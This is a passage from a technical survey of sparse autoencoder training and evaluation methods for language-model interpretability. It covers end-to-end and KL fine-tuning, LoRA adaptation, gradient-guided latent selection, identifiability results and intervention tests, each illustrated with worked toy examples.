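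Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and their results support it. The SAE trained only on the output had much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE. Two such SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different directions, while two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. If many dictionaries produce the same output, matching the output is weak evidence that any one of them contains the network's features.

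Part of the error is a difference in scale. Excluding the first token, the output-only SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 were on average 31% as long as the original activations. Later layers rescale their inputs before using them, so a vector that is too short can still give the right prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations before comparing them. This reduced the errors considerably, but the output-only SAE still had the largest error.

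Adding the later layers to the loss penalizes most alternative routes. If the next layer keeps $v$ and $w$ separate, putting the information in the wrong place will change that layer's activation. In the experiments, the errors at later layers fell almost to those of the ordinary SAE, and most of the gain in sparsity remained. The learned directions also became stable across random seeds.

This only partly answers the objection. If the next layer adds $v$ and $w$, no later activation will show which one the SAE used. The extra terms also bring back squared error, so, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, a direction that is large at later layers can again take up latents without mattering to the output.

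Other researchers have varied which predictions to compare. One baseline in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) replaces the activations on one stretch of text and trains the SAE on predictions for the stretch that follows. This rewards the SAE for keeping information that the model uses only later.

### A short fine-tune at the end

Besides taking longer, end-to-end training has less obvious drawbacks. Ordinary training can stop running the network at the layer of interest, save and shuffle the activations, and reuse them for several SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole network, twice forward and once backward, for each SAE. Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that end-to-end training can require up to 48 times as much network computation for six SAEs at a middle layer.

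Karvonen's alternative is to train an SAE on reconstruction as usual and use the output only for the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in the main experiments. The loss in this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL} \right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ changes with every batch but counts as a constant when the gradients are calculated, because otherwise the KL terms would cancel and leave only squared error. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 400 and the total is $\tfrac{1}{2}(200 + 200) = 200$. The two losses contribute equally and the total equals the squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly the right strength. Scaling by batch is useful because the ratio of the two losses varied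 from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers. Other researchers use a fixed weight instead. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, sets it to 0.1 and fine-tunes only the decoder.

The fine-tune reduced downstream loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and 40, 80 or 160 of them active, it matched or outperformed training on both losses from the start and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged. Using KL alone in the final stage, instead of mixing it with squared error, made reconstruction much worse and barely changed downstream loss.

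The fine-tuned SAEs were not clearly better on SAEBench. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal |
| TopK | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes in TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because their sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly.

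SAEs trained on both losses from the start did notably worse than ordinary ones on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. This may be because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts, which makes the data in each batch more alike. But the scores hardly changed when Karvonen raised the batch size from 2 to 32 texts during fine-tuning, which is some evidence against this explanation. These SAEs may instead follow the network more closely, and do worse because the benchmarks give higher scores for tidier concepts than the network uses. The data don't rule this out, but it doesn't easily explain a low RAVEL score, because RAVEL measures how the model's answers change when researchers change latents.

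The comparison also leaves out Braun and colleagues' best version, which trains the SAE to match activations at later layers. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs instead combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer.

### Adapting the network to the SAE

Another approach keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the network around it. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with little compute. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that $Wx$ becomes $Wx + ABx$. Chen and colleagues insert a trained SAE and train only $A$ and $B$ to match the original network's predictions.

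On the Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training reduced downstream loss by 30 to 55%. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the combined method reached a prediction loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, compared with 243 hours for the end-to-end SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE was also slower but eventually reached a lower loss. Although predictions improved on average, they got worse on 37% of tokens.

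Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were in the network at once, as circuit analysis requires. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the prediction loss from 7.83 to 2.78. The high loss before adaptation also shows how quickly reconstruction errors add up across layers, and why Marks and colleagues had to keep their error terms.

Other tests showed small gains. The best score for spurious correlation removal rose from 0.448 to 0.526 and the score for sparse probing from 0.732 to 0.760, while absorption barely changed. Chen and colleagues also steered with latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. In the adapted model, steering raised the likelihood of related texts by 0.4 to 2.5 points more than in the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. It had little effect on unrelated texts, except that the machine learning latent made them slightly less likely.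 Without the SAE, the adapted models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The obvious drawback for interpretability is that the researcher ends up explaining a different network. Chen and colleagues reply that anyone who inserts an SAE is already studying an altered network, and that theirs behaves more like the original. They also found that activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to the original ones, so the lower loss doesn't seem to come from the network computing its output in an unusual way. This defence is fair when the SAE stays in the network, but weaker when researchers use its latents to explain the unmodified model.

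Karvonen found that, on the same kind of SAE, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole network and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE also leaves the network unchanged, so it is the better default for explaining an existing model.

Adaptation lowers downstream loss by up to half without changing the SAE's directions, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better directions. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the gain from adapting all the later layers, which suggests that the correction is simple. For example, if an SAE always returned $v$ at half its proper value, the next layer could double it.

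Karvonen's experiments support the same conclusion. A very small (rank-2) change to the SAE's weights achieved more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. Adding a small linear layer after the SAE achieved about 60% of that benefit, but adding one to an already fine-tuned SAE gained almost nothing. The methods seem to correct the same error, and much of it is easy to fix without learning new features.

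### Letting gradients choose the latents

The Gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and changes which latents fire. It is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by their likely effect on the output as well as by their score. Let $s_i$ be the score of latent $i$, let $d_i$ be its direction, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest values of

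$$s_i + \beta\, s_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert .$$

The second term is $\beta$ times an attribution, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the latent were set to zero. The selected latents keep their ordinary values.

In the two-coordinate example, the scores are 3 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$, so a plain TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps $u$. If the next word is "are", the gradient is about −0.009 along $u$ and −0.364 along $v$. With $\beta = 20$, the ranking becomes

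$$u:\; 3 + 20 \times 3 \times 0.009 \approx 3.5, \qquad v:\; 0.5 + 20 \times 0.5 \times 0.364 \approx 4.1 ,$$

and the SAE keeps $v$. Olmo and colleagues used $\beta = 10^5$, which sounds extreme, but typical gradients along their latents were only 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The second term was therefore usually two or three times the first.

Training updates only the selected latents. Latents with little effect on the output are rarely selected, so the SAE has to reconstruct activations mainly from directions that have a larger effect.

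For GPT-2 small, Olmo and colleagues trained Gradient SAEs with 15,360 latents on about 14 million tokens from layer 7. These SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as plain TopK SAEs and slightly lower downstream loss, especially with more latents active. With 32 active latents, 34% of the Gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Gradient SAEs also had lower downstream loss in larger GPT-2 models. Three people who judged latents without knowing which SAE they came from found Gradient SAE latents about as easy to interpret as TopK latents, and end-to-end latents slightly harder.

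The larger difference was in steering. For each latent, the researchers listed the tokens that its direction most directly promotes, added the direction to activations from unrelated texts, and measured how much more likely those tokens became. On average, the increase was more than five times as large for Gradient SAE latents as for TopK latents, and other tokens gained less probability. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both SAEs, and the Gradient SAE's average was higher mainly because fewer of its latents had no effect. This makes it less likely that training had simply produced unnaturally powerful directions.

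This is good evidence that gradients help an SAE find latents that drive the output. But the test counts only tokens that a direction promotes directly, so a latent that affects the output through several later layers could matter just as much and still score badly. Chen and colleagues chose not to use the test because it departs from recommended practice for evaluating steering.

In a gradient SAE, which latents activate depends on the gradient of the prediction loss as well as on the activation. That loss depends on the word that comes next, so the same activation can activate different latents if the text continues differently. This makes it harder to describe a latent as a detector of something in the activation, and it could give the SAE a small advantage in downstream loss. Using the SAE after training also requires a backward pass through part of the network.

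Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effects of very small changes. Olmo and colleagues note that networks may be insensitive to small disturbances but respond strongly to larger ones. In those cases, the gradient would underestimate a latent's importance.

It is unclear how using gradients affects feature splitting. The latents of Gradient SAEs were more similar to their nearest neighbours than those of other SAEs, the opposite of what Braun and colleagues found for end-to-end training. Their directions were most crowded where the output was most sensitive. Olmo and colleagues did not test whether the additional latents represent useful distinctions or redundant copies.

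### A causally selected core for Matryoshka SAEs

Training on the network's output or its gradients does not remove the incentive for absorption. In the elephant example, the correct code and the absorbing code both reconstruct every activation exactly, so the later layers and output are the same under either code, but the absorbing code uses fewer latents. If the animal and elephant directions push the output the same way, a latent that combines them has an attribution equal to the sum of theirs, so a Gradient SAE is more likely to select it. A natural response is to combine causal information with a loss that protects general latents.

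Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by repeatedly training a Matryoshka SAE and keeping its most influential general latents. They call the latents they keep the core. Each cycle has four steps:

1. They train a Matryoshka SAE in which the core takes part in every nested reconstruction.
2. They score each latent in the smallest nested dictionary by attribution. On one token, the score is $\lvert z_i\, d_i \cdot g \rvert$. They use each latent's 99th percentile over many tokens, which gives weight to latents that matter a lot on some inputs without relying on a single extreme case.
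3. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the next core.
4. They start a new SAE with the encoder weights of the core copied and frozen. Everything else starts afresh, including the core's decoder directions.

For the single token in the two-coordinate example, the scores are 0.18 for $v$ and 0.03 for $u$. $v$ alone accounts for 87% of the total, just short of the 90% threshold, so the rule is fairly generous and would keep both directions.

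Martin-Linares and Ling started from a public Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, and ran seven cycles. The cores from the last two cycles had 197 latents in common. They froze the encoder weights of these latents in new SAEs at several sparsity levels and tested them on SAEBench. The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, with the clearest gains on absorption and RAVEL. However, when few latents were active, the new SAEs' latents were much harder for an automatic judge to label.

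Two design choices could explain the lower absorption. In the main version, the sparsity limit doesn't apply to the core, so silencing a core latent doesn't make room for another latent. The frozen encoder may also matter, because absorption changes the animal latent's encoder weights from $a$ to $a - e$, and weights frozen at $a$ can't change. A latent that was already absorbing when it entered the core would stay that way. A control that applied the sparsity limit to every latent showed the same overall trends, which fits the second explanation.

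Neither explanation requires attribution to have picked the right latents. Martin-Linares and Ling compared their core with 197 randomly initialised encoder directions. The SAE with the random core almost stopped using it during training, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using it. This shows that the distilled directions are useful for reconstruction, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat. A stronger control would use 197 latents from the same trained SAE, chosen at random or by how often they fire. Without it, the experiment can't separate the benefit of causal selection from the benefit of reusing trained directions.

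The selected latents also depend on the settings. Many of the same latents reappeared in later cores at only two of the tested sparsity levels, 160 and 320 active latents. Even in the final core, the frozen weights fix only the direction that a latent responds to, so its threshold and its effect on the reconstruction can change each time. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which is more accurate than the original title because the evidence for consistency is stronger than the evidence for causal importance.

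Martin-Linares and Ling note that ablating latents would measure their importance more directly than attribution does, but would take more computation. None of these methods ablates individual latents during training. End-to-end training, Karvonen's fine-tune and low-rank adaptation measure the effect of replacing a whole activation, while Gradient SAEs and the distilled core rely on gradient estimates. A latent can therefore do well under any of these methods without ever being changed on its own to test its effect.

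## Training on interventions on single latents

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found latents that tracked the grammar of a text, but changing them had no effect on the network's output. They responded by including interventions on latents in the training loss. Other researchers have tried to give latents isolated effects without intervening during training, by changing the dictionary's geometry, the activations that the SAE reconstructs, or its training data.

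### Latents that track grammar without affecting it

Menon and colleagues trained small language models on three artificial languages with known grammars: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences with a subject, verb and object. The models had two layers and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of their output was grammatical. The SAEs took the first layer's output as input and had between 128 and 1,024 latents.

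The TopK SAEs learned several latents with clear meanings. In the arithmetic language, one latent fired exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the formula. In English, the SAEs learned latents for each part of speech.

To test these latents, the researchers fixed one at a chosen value and let the model continue generating text. Setting the arithmetic latent to zero, its maximum or the negative of its maximum should change how many more expressions the model generates, but it had no effect in the paper's four examples. At every setting, the model generated 4, 1, 2 and 8 more, as the grammar required. Fixing the adjective latent also had almost no effect on which parts of speech the model produced. The network may still use both concepts, but these latents don't control them.

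### Comparing mixed latents with mixed outputs

The remedy adds a third term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha S + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big( F\big(w z + (1-w) z'\big),\;\; w F(z) + (1-w) F(z') \Big).$$

Here $S$ is the sparsity penalty, and $z$ and $z'$ are the latents' values on two tokens. The function $F$ computes everything after the latents, from the decoder to the model's scores for the next token, and $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference between the output for the mixed latents and the same mixture of the two original outputs.

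For example, suppose a single latent has the value 1 on one token and 3 on the other, and $w$ is 0.5. The mixed value is 2. If the output is twice the latent's value, $F(2) = 4$ is halfway between $F(1) = 2$ and $F(3) = 6$, so the loss is zero. If the output is the square of the value, $F(2)$ is still 4, but the halfway point between $F(1) = 1$ and $F(3) = 9$ is 5, so the loss is 1.

Menon and colleagues pair each token with the token in the same text whose latent values are closest to its own. This keeps the changes to latent values small, although several latents can still change at once. They decided against simply rewarding large ablation effects because that would encourage arbitrary changes in the output and could mix concepts together.

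With this loss, the English SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that affected the output as predicted. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, and raising the adjective latent made nouns more common. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the researchers fixed the latent at every token, including those that weren't adjectives.

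The loss is zero whenever $F$ is linear, so it pushes the SAE towards directions that affect the output through nearly linear paths. Menon and colleagues argue that this favours directions read by the MLP over those read by attention, which is more strongly nonlinear. In their grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the model doesn't need attention to predict it, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The method found no such latents for nouns, nor any in the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the model has to keep count.

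The loss is also zero for a latent that has no effect, so it doesn't directly reward influence, and it isn't obvious why the latents gained any. The evidence comes from a few latents in two-layer models with tiny vocabularies, and Menon and colleagues call it a proof of concept. There appears to be no published test of this loss on a full language model.

### Reducing overlap between directions

Editing one latent can change the scores of others if their directions overlap. Adding $\delta d_j$ to the activation changes its dot product with another direction $d_k$ by $\delta\, (d_j \cdot d_k)$, which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. In the French recipe example, adding $5 d_C = (3, 4)$ raises the French latent's score by 3 and the cooking latent's by 4.

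Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, therefore penalise overlap between decoder directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (d_j \cdot d_k)^2 .$$

Their SAE has 65,536 latents and therefore about two billion pairs of directions, so at each training step they calculate the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen latents.

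In the elephant example, this penalty discourages absorption, unlike the orthogonality penalty in H-SAE (Muchane et al.). The correct directions $a$ and $e$ don't overlap, while the absorbing latent's direction, $(a+e)/\sqrt{2}$, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $a$. However, Miller and colleagues did not test for absorption. The penalty could also distort features that overlap in the network, such as those for similar dog breeds.

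They prove an upper bound on the difference between the intended and actual effects of an edit, under a simplified model of how the network reads its activations. The bound shrinks as the average squared overlap between directions falls, but 65,536 directions can't all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard result, implies that their typical cosine similarity is at least about 0.02. An edit of size $\delta$ therefore changes each of the other latents' scores only a little, but the squares of these changes add up to at least $27\delta^2$ on average. In a TopK SAE, most of these small changes would not make a latent fire. The theorem doesn't account for this cut-off, so it is more useful as an argument for reducing overlap than as an estimate of how much an edit affects other latents in practice.

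### Swapping names in maths problems

Miller and colleagues started from a public TopK SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned it with the penalty on a dataset of worked maths problems. They then froze the SAE's decoder, left the SAE in the network, and trained the language model on the same problems with low-rank adaptation, also updating the SAE's encoder. This second stage is similar to the method of Chen and colleagues, but they aimed to reproduce the original model's predictions, whereas Miller and colleagues taught the model a new task. The results therefore show that a network can learn to use less entangled directions, but not that the original network already used them.

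For the test, the researchers chose 12 latents for male first names and 30 word problems about a man or boy. Wherever a name appeared, they turned off its latent and set another name's latent to 200. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct solutions stayed between about 60% and 66% at every penalty and insertion value they tried.

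In one example, after the latent for "Mike" was replaced with one that fired on aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still gave the correct answer, 624.

The higher success rate shows that edits were more effective, but the penalty was meant to make them more isolated. Two other measures test isolation more directly. One is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the edit. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the mix of active latents changed (0 means no change).

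| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original tokens kept | Change in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.3% | 0.214 |

Only the strongest penalty did better than no penalty, and the improvement was slight. The two weaker penalties made both measures worse, so the evidence for less leakage is much weaker than the evidence for more successful swaps. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so the test provides little evidence about edits to concepts that the solution depends on.

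### Leaving out what earlier layers predict

Overlap is also a problem between SAEs at different layers. The residual stream carries much of its content forward, so SAEs trained separately on two layers partly describe the same information. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, train each later SAE only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict. For layers 6 and 12, for example, they first fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that predict the later activation from the earlier one, then train the second SAE on the remainder:

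$$r_{12} = x_{12} - (A x_6 + c), \qquad \hat{x}_{12} = A \hat{x}_6 + c + \hat{r}_{12} .$$

The right-hand equation adds the prediction back to recover a full activation. Suppose that the activation at layer 6 is (3, 0), which represents that a text is French, and that layer 12 adds that it is about cooking, giving (3, 4). If $A$ copies the earlier activation and $c$ is zero, the remainder is (0, 4). The second SAE then needs only a cooking latent, whereas an ordinary SAE with one active latent would use a "French recipe" latent.

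Poduval and colleagues compared these residualized SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs by replacing the activations at several layers at once. On Gemma-2-9B, they used three sets of four to seven layers. Replacing the layers in order raised the model's prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. On Pythia-1.4B, with four layers replaced, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents per layer.

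On Pythia, the residualized SAEs had a lower loss than ordinary ones at the higher settings, even though they explained less of the variance at every setting (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%). The comparison isn't equal, though, because a residualized reconstruction at the last of four layers combines the outputs of all four SAEs. It can therefore draw on four times as many active latents as an ordinary one, and it also uses the fitted matrices. Some of the reduction in loss may come from this extra capacity.

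The researchers also tested whether the damage from replacing several layers equals the sum of the damage from replacing each alone. With ordinary SAEs, the combined damage on Pythia was far smaller than the sum. With residualized SAEs, the two were much closer when at least 80 latents were active per layer. This makes the combined damage easier to predict but is not in itself an improvement.

Residualized SAEs usually did better than ordinary SAEs on targeted probe perturbation when the researchers ablated selected latents in every layer at once. They usually did worse on spurious correlation removal. With 160 active latents per layer, they scored −0.124 on that test, compared with −0.013 for ordinary SAEs. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse. Removing repeated information from later layers therefore doesn't reliably isolate a concept.

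### What identifiability means

The methods so far encourage useful directions but don't guarantee that training will find the right ones. A method is identifiable if, given enough data that meet its assumptions, every optimal solution recovers the true concepts apart from their order and scale. Ordinary SAEs aren't identifiable in general, as the absorbing code in the elephant example shows.

A weaker guarantee, linear identifiability, ensures only that the learned directions are an invertible mixture of the true ones, which isn't enough for steering. For example, if the true directions for animals and elephants are $a$ and $e$, the learned directions could be $a + e$ and $a - e$. Together these contain all the information about animals and elephants, but moving along either changes both concepts.

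### Sparse shift autoencoders

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) get the stronger guarantee by learning from differences between texts. Their example is a pair of product descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each involves five concepts, but only three change. Several concepts may change at once, and the method doesn't need labels for the ones that do.

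A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between the two activations, $\Delta x = \tilde{x} - x$, and reconstructs it from a few latents. It has no activation function, so a latent can be negative when a concept decreases. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of non-zero latents. (In practice, the limit applies to the sum of their absolute values.)

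The theorem guarantees that each decoder direction changes exactly one concept, provided that the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts and four assumptions hold:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes in the data span the whole space of varying concepts.
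4. The changes are diverse enough. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first without the second, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously instead of taking a few fixed values or always moving together.

The elephant example shows why the fourth assumption matters. As before, 10% of texts are about elephants, 20% are about other animals and 70% are about neither. If we pair texts at random, the two codes need the following numbers of latents:

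| Pair | Share of pairs | Difference | Correct directions $a$, $e$ | Absorbing directions $a$, $a+e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal and other animal | 28% | $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| No animal and elephant | 14% | $a + e$ | 2 | 1 |
| Other animal and elephant | 4% | $e$ | 1 | 2 |
| Same kind | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The absorbing directions are sparser here, so learning from differences doesn't prevent absorption. The theorem doesn't apply because each concept is either on or off, and its change has a fixed size. If the animal and elephant parts instead varied independently in the second kind of pair, the absorbing code would need two latents there, and its average would rise to 0.64, above the correct code's 0.60.

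Continuous variation can violate the other half of the assumption. If "animal" had a slightly different strength in every text, no pair would change "elephant" alone. This is a serious problem for randomly paired texts, because hardly any concept is likely to have exactly the same strength in both. Random pairs would probably also vary more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which violates the second assumption. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing any two texts from a dataset, but their main tests use benchmarks with deliberately contrasting pairs, which fit the theory better.

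They trained SSAEs on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how closely the latents correlated with known concepts, with 1 being a perfect match. The linear probes in the last column had access to the concept labels:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, single words | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Professional biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
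| TruthfulQA (truthful and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large on the word dataset, which the researchers built to have correlated concepts, but it nearly disappears on TruthfulQA and refusal. The SSAE's score on the biographies varied widely between runs (a spread of 0.21).

The SSAEs also did well at steering. An SSAE direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary SAEs did no better on those words than simple baselines. When the researchers steered the model's writing about jobs associated with men, the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than Gemma Scope's. They used gender labels to pick the direction, so this step was supervised.

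When Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more latents than there were varying concepts, the latents matched the true concepts substantially less well, but steering became more accurate. This complicates the link between identifiability and control. The setting with extra latents is more realistic, because researchers working with real text don't know the true number of concepts.

### Causal differentiating concepts

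*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) instead uses variation in the model's behaviour. Its method compresses the final layer into a few latents that should explain one chosen behaviour, rather than trying to decompose the whole activation.

In the main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs "yes" for doctors and lawyers and "no" for painters and teachers. For medium-income jobs, it outputs "yes" more often for men than for women. The probability of "yes" therefore falls into four groups: high earners, men with medium-income jobs, women with medium-income jobs, and low earners. The method needs these groups, which can come from clustering the model's answers, but not labels for gender or occupation.

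A causal differentiating concept is one that must change to move an input from one group to another, and whose change is enough for at least some inputs. Gender separates the two medium-income groups, and occupation separates high earners from low earners. The method looks for latents with this property by training on two objectives:

1. The latents must predict the group through a logit-linear rule, meaning that each group's score is a weighted sum of the latents before the scores become probabilities.
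2. For each pair of groups $k$ and $l$, there must be inputs whose latents differ by a vector $\delta_{kl}$ with only one non-zero entry. Training samples inputs from both groups and minimises $\lVert z_l - z_k - \delta_{kl} \rVert^2$ for the best-matching pair. Together, the vectors must cover every latent.

The first objective alone recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a constant shift. When the second is added, the theorem guarantees recovery of the true concepts up to order and scale, if the behaviour follows a logit-linear rule and every concept separates some pair of groups on its own.

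A model's real behaviour may violate either assumption. A logit-linear rule can't describe a response that the model gives only when exactly one of two concepts is present. And if two concepts must always change together to alter the answer, no single latent separates the groups. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of single changes is hard to check for a given model.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for real biographies, but with simulated answers that depended only on gender and occupation. A disentanglement score measures whether each latent captures at most one of the two, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.05 for a version trained to reconstruct and predict without the second objective.

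In public SAEs with 32,000 latents, the two latents that best predicted the answer scored at most 0.49 at any layer. Using labels to choose the best latent for each concept raised the highest score to 0.76. The comparison favours the new method, because that method trains on the behaviour groups while an SAE has to describe everything in the activation. Still, the result shows that the few SAE latents that matter for a particular behaviour can be hard to find.

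Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's refusals, with three groups based on how likely the model was to refuse. Plotting the two learned latents showed separation along the axes between harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. They interpreted one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic, but they based these labels on the plot because the true concepts are unknown. The causal claim here rests on the method's assumptions, because they left steering to future work and did not change either latent to see whether the model would refuse.

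## Intervention tests of trained latents

Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) looked for the latents behind this answer using a statistical score that ranks latents by how closely their activity tracks the model's answers across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, although it altered the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked latent. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering it.

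Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Their main experiments suggest the mismatch is widespread. This matters for any kind of SAE, because researchers usually choose latents by what activates them and then use them to change the model.

### Predicting an effect from a correlation

To predict what an intervention will do, Guo and colleagues use its attribution, averaged over prompts:

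$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\big].$$

Here $F(x)$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta(x)$ is the change the intervention makes to the activation. Steering makes the same change on every prompt, while ablation makes a change that depends on how strongly the latent fires. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which can be reused for every latent.

A correlation can't replace this measure. Suppose a "Turkey" latent and an "official language" latent always fire with equal strength, and only the second affects the answer. A linear probe on the "Turkey" latent predicts the answer perfectly. It also implies that raising this latent by 1 will raise the output by as much as raising both would, but the true effect is zero. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the observed prompts never vary,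 no score computed from those prompts' activations and outputs can determine the edit's effect. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on all of those prompts and still respond differently to the edit.

The tests covered four pairs of a language model and a public SAE, on tasks such as recalling capitals and two-digit subtraction. For the latents that the statistical score selected, the attribution was typically 3 to 5% of the effect implied by a probe. Attribution matched the measured effects of small steering steps almost exactly. It also correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

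The probe did worse than guessing partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for a latent that fired earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong answer. This affected about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

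Attribution also helped to choose latents. It ranked the latent with the strongest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the statistical score did so in 3 and the probe in 1. This supports using gradients in designs such as Gradient SAEs, at least for changes of a natural size. However, a latent with a large effect may not have the effect its label implies, and none of the four SAEs was hierarchical or causally trained.

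### How ablation and steering can mislead

Ablating one latent at a time can miss a real effect when several latents carry the same information. Suppose two latents both represent French, each with a value of 3, and the model's preference for French words grows with their sum until the sum reaches 3, then levels off. Ablating either latent alone leaves a sum of 3, so the preference stays the same. Ablating both removes it. Gradient-based attributions also miss the effect. They are zero for both latents because a small change in either one doesn't affect the preference when the sum is 6.

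Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few latents can change the model's behaviour even when many latents share a concept, whereas ablation must cover all of them to remove the concept. SAEBench therefore ablates sets of 5 to 500 latents at a time.

An ablation also does nothing if the latent isn't active. Bal tested a deliberately poor SAE on the toy network described earlier. In the first run, 17 of its 22 best-matching latents never fired when their feature appeared alone, so ablating them had exactly zero effect. An ablation result should therefore come with the latent's firing rate, since a zero can mean either that an active latent has no influence or that the latent didn't fire.

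Strong steering can distort the output by taking the activation outside its normal range. For example, the French recipe's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding 20 times the French direction gives (23, 4). Later layers rescale their inputs, and rescaling this vector to length 5 gives about (4.9, 0.9). The cooking component falls from 4 to about 0.9, even though the steering direction has no cooking component.

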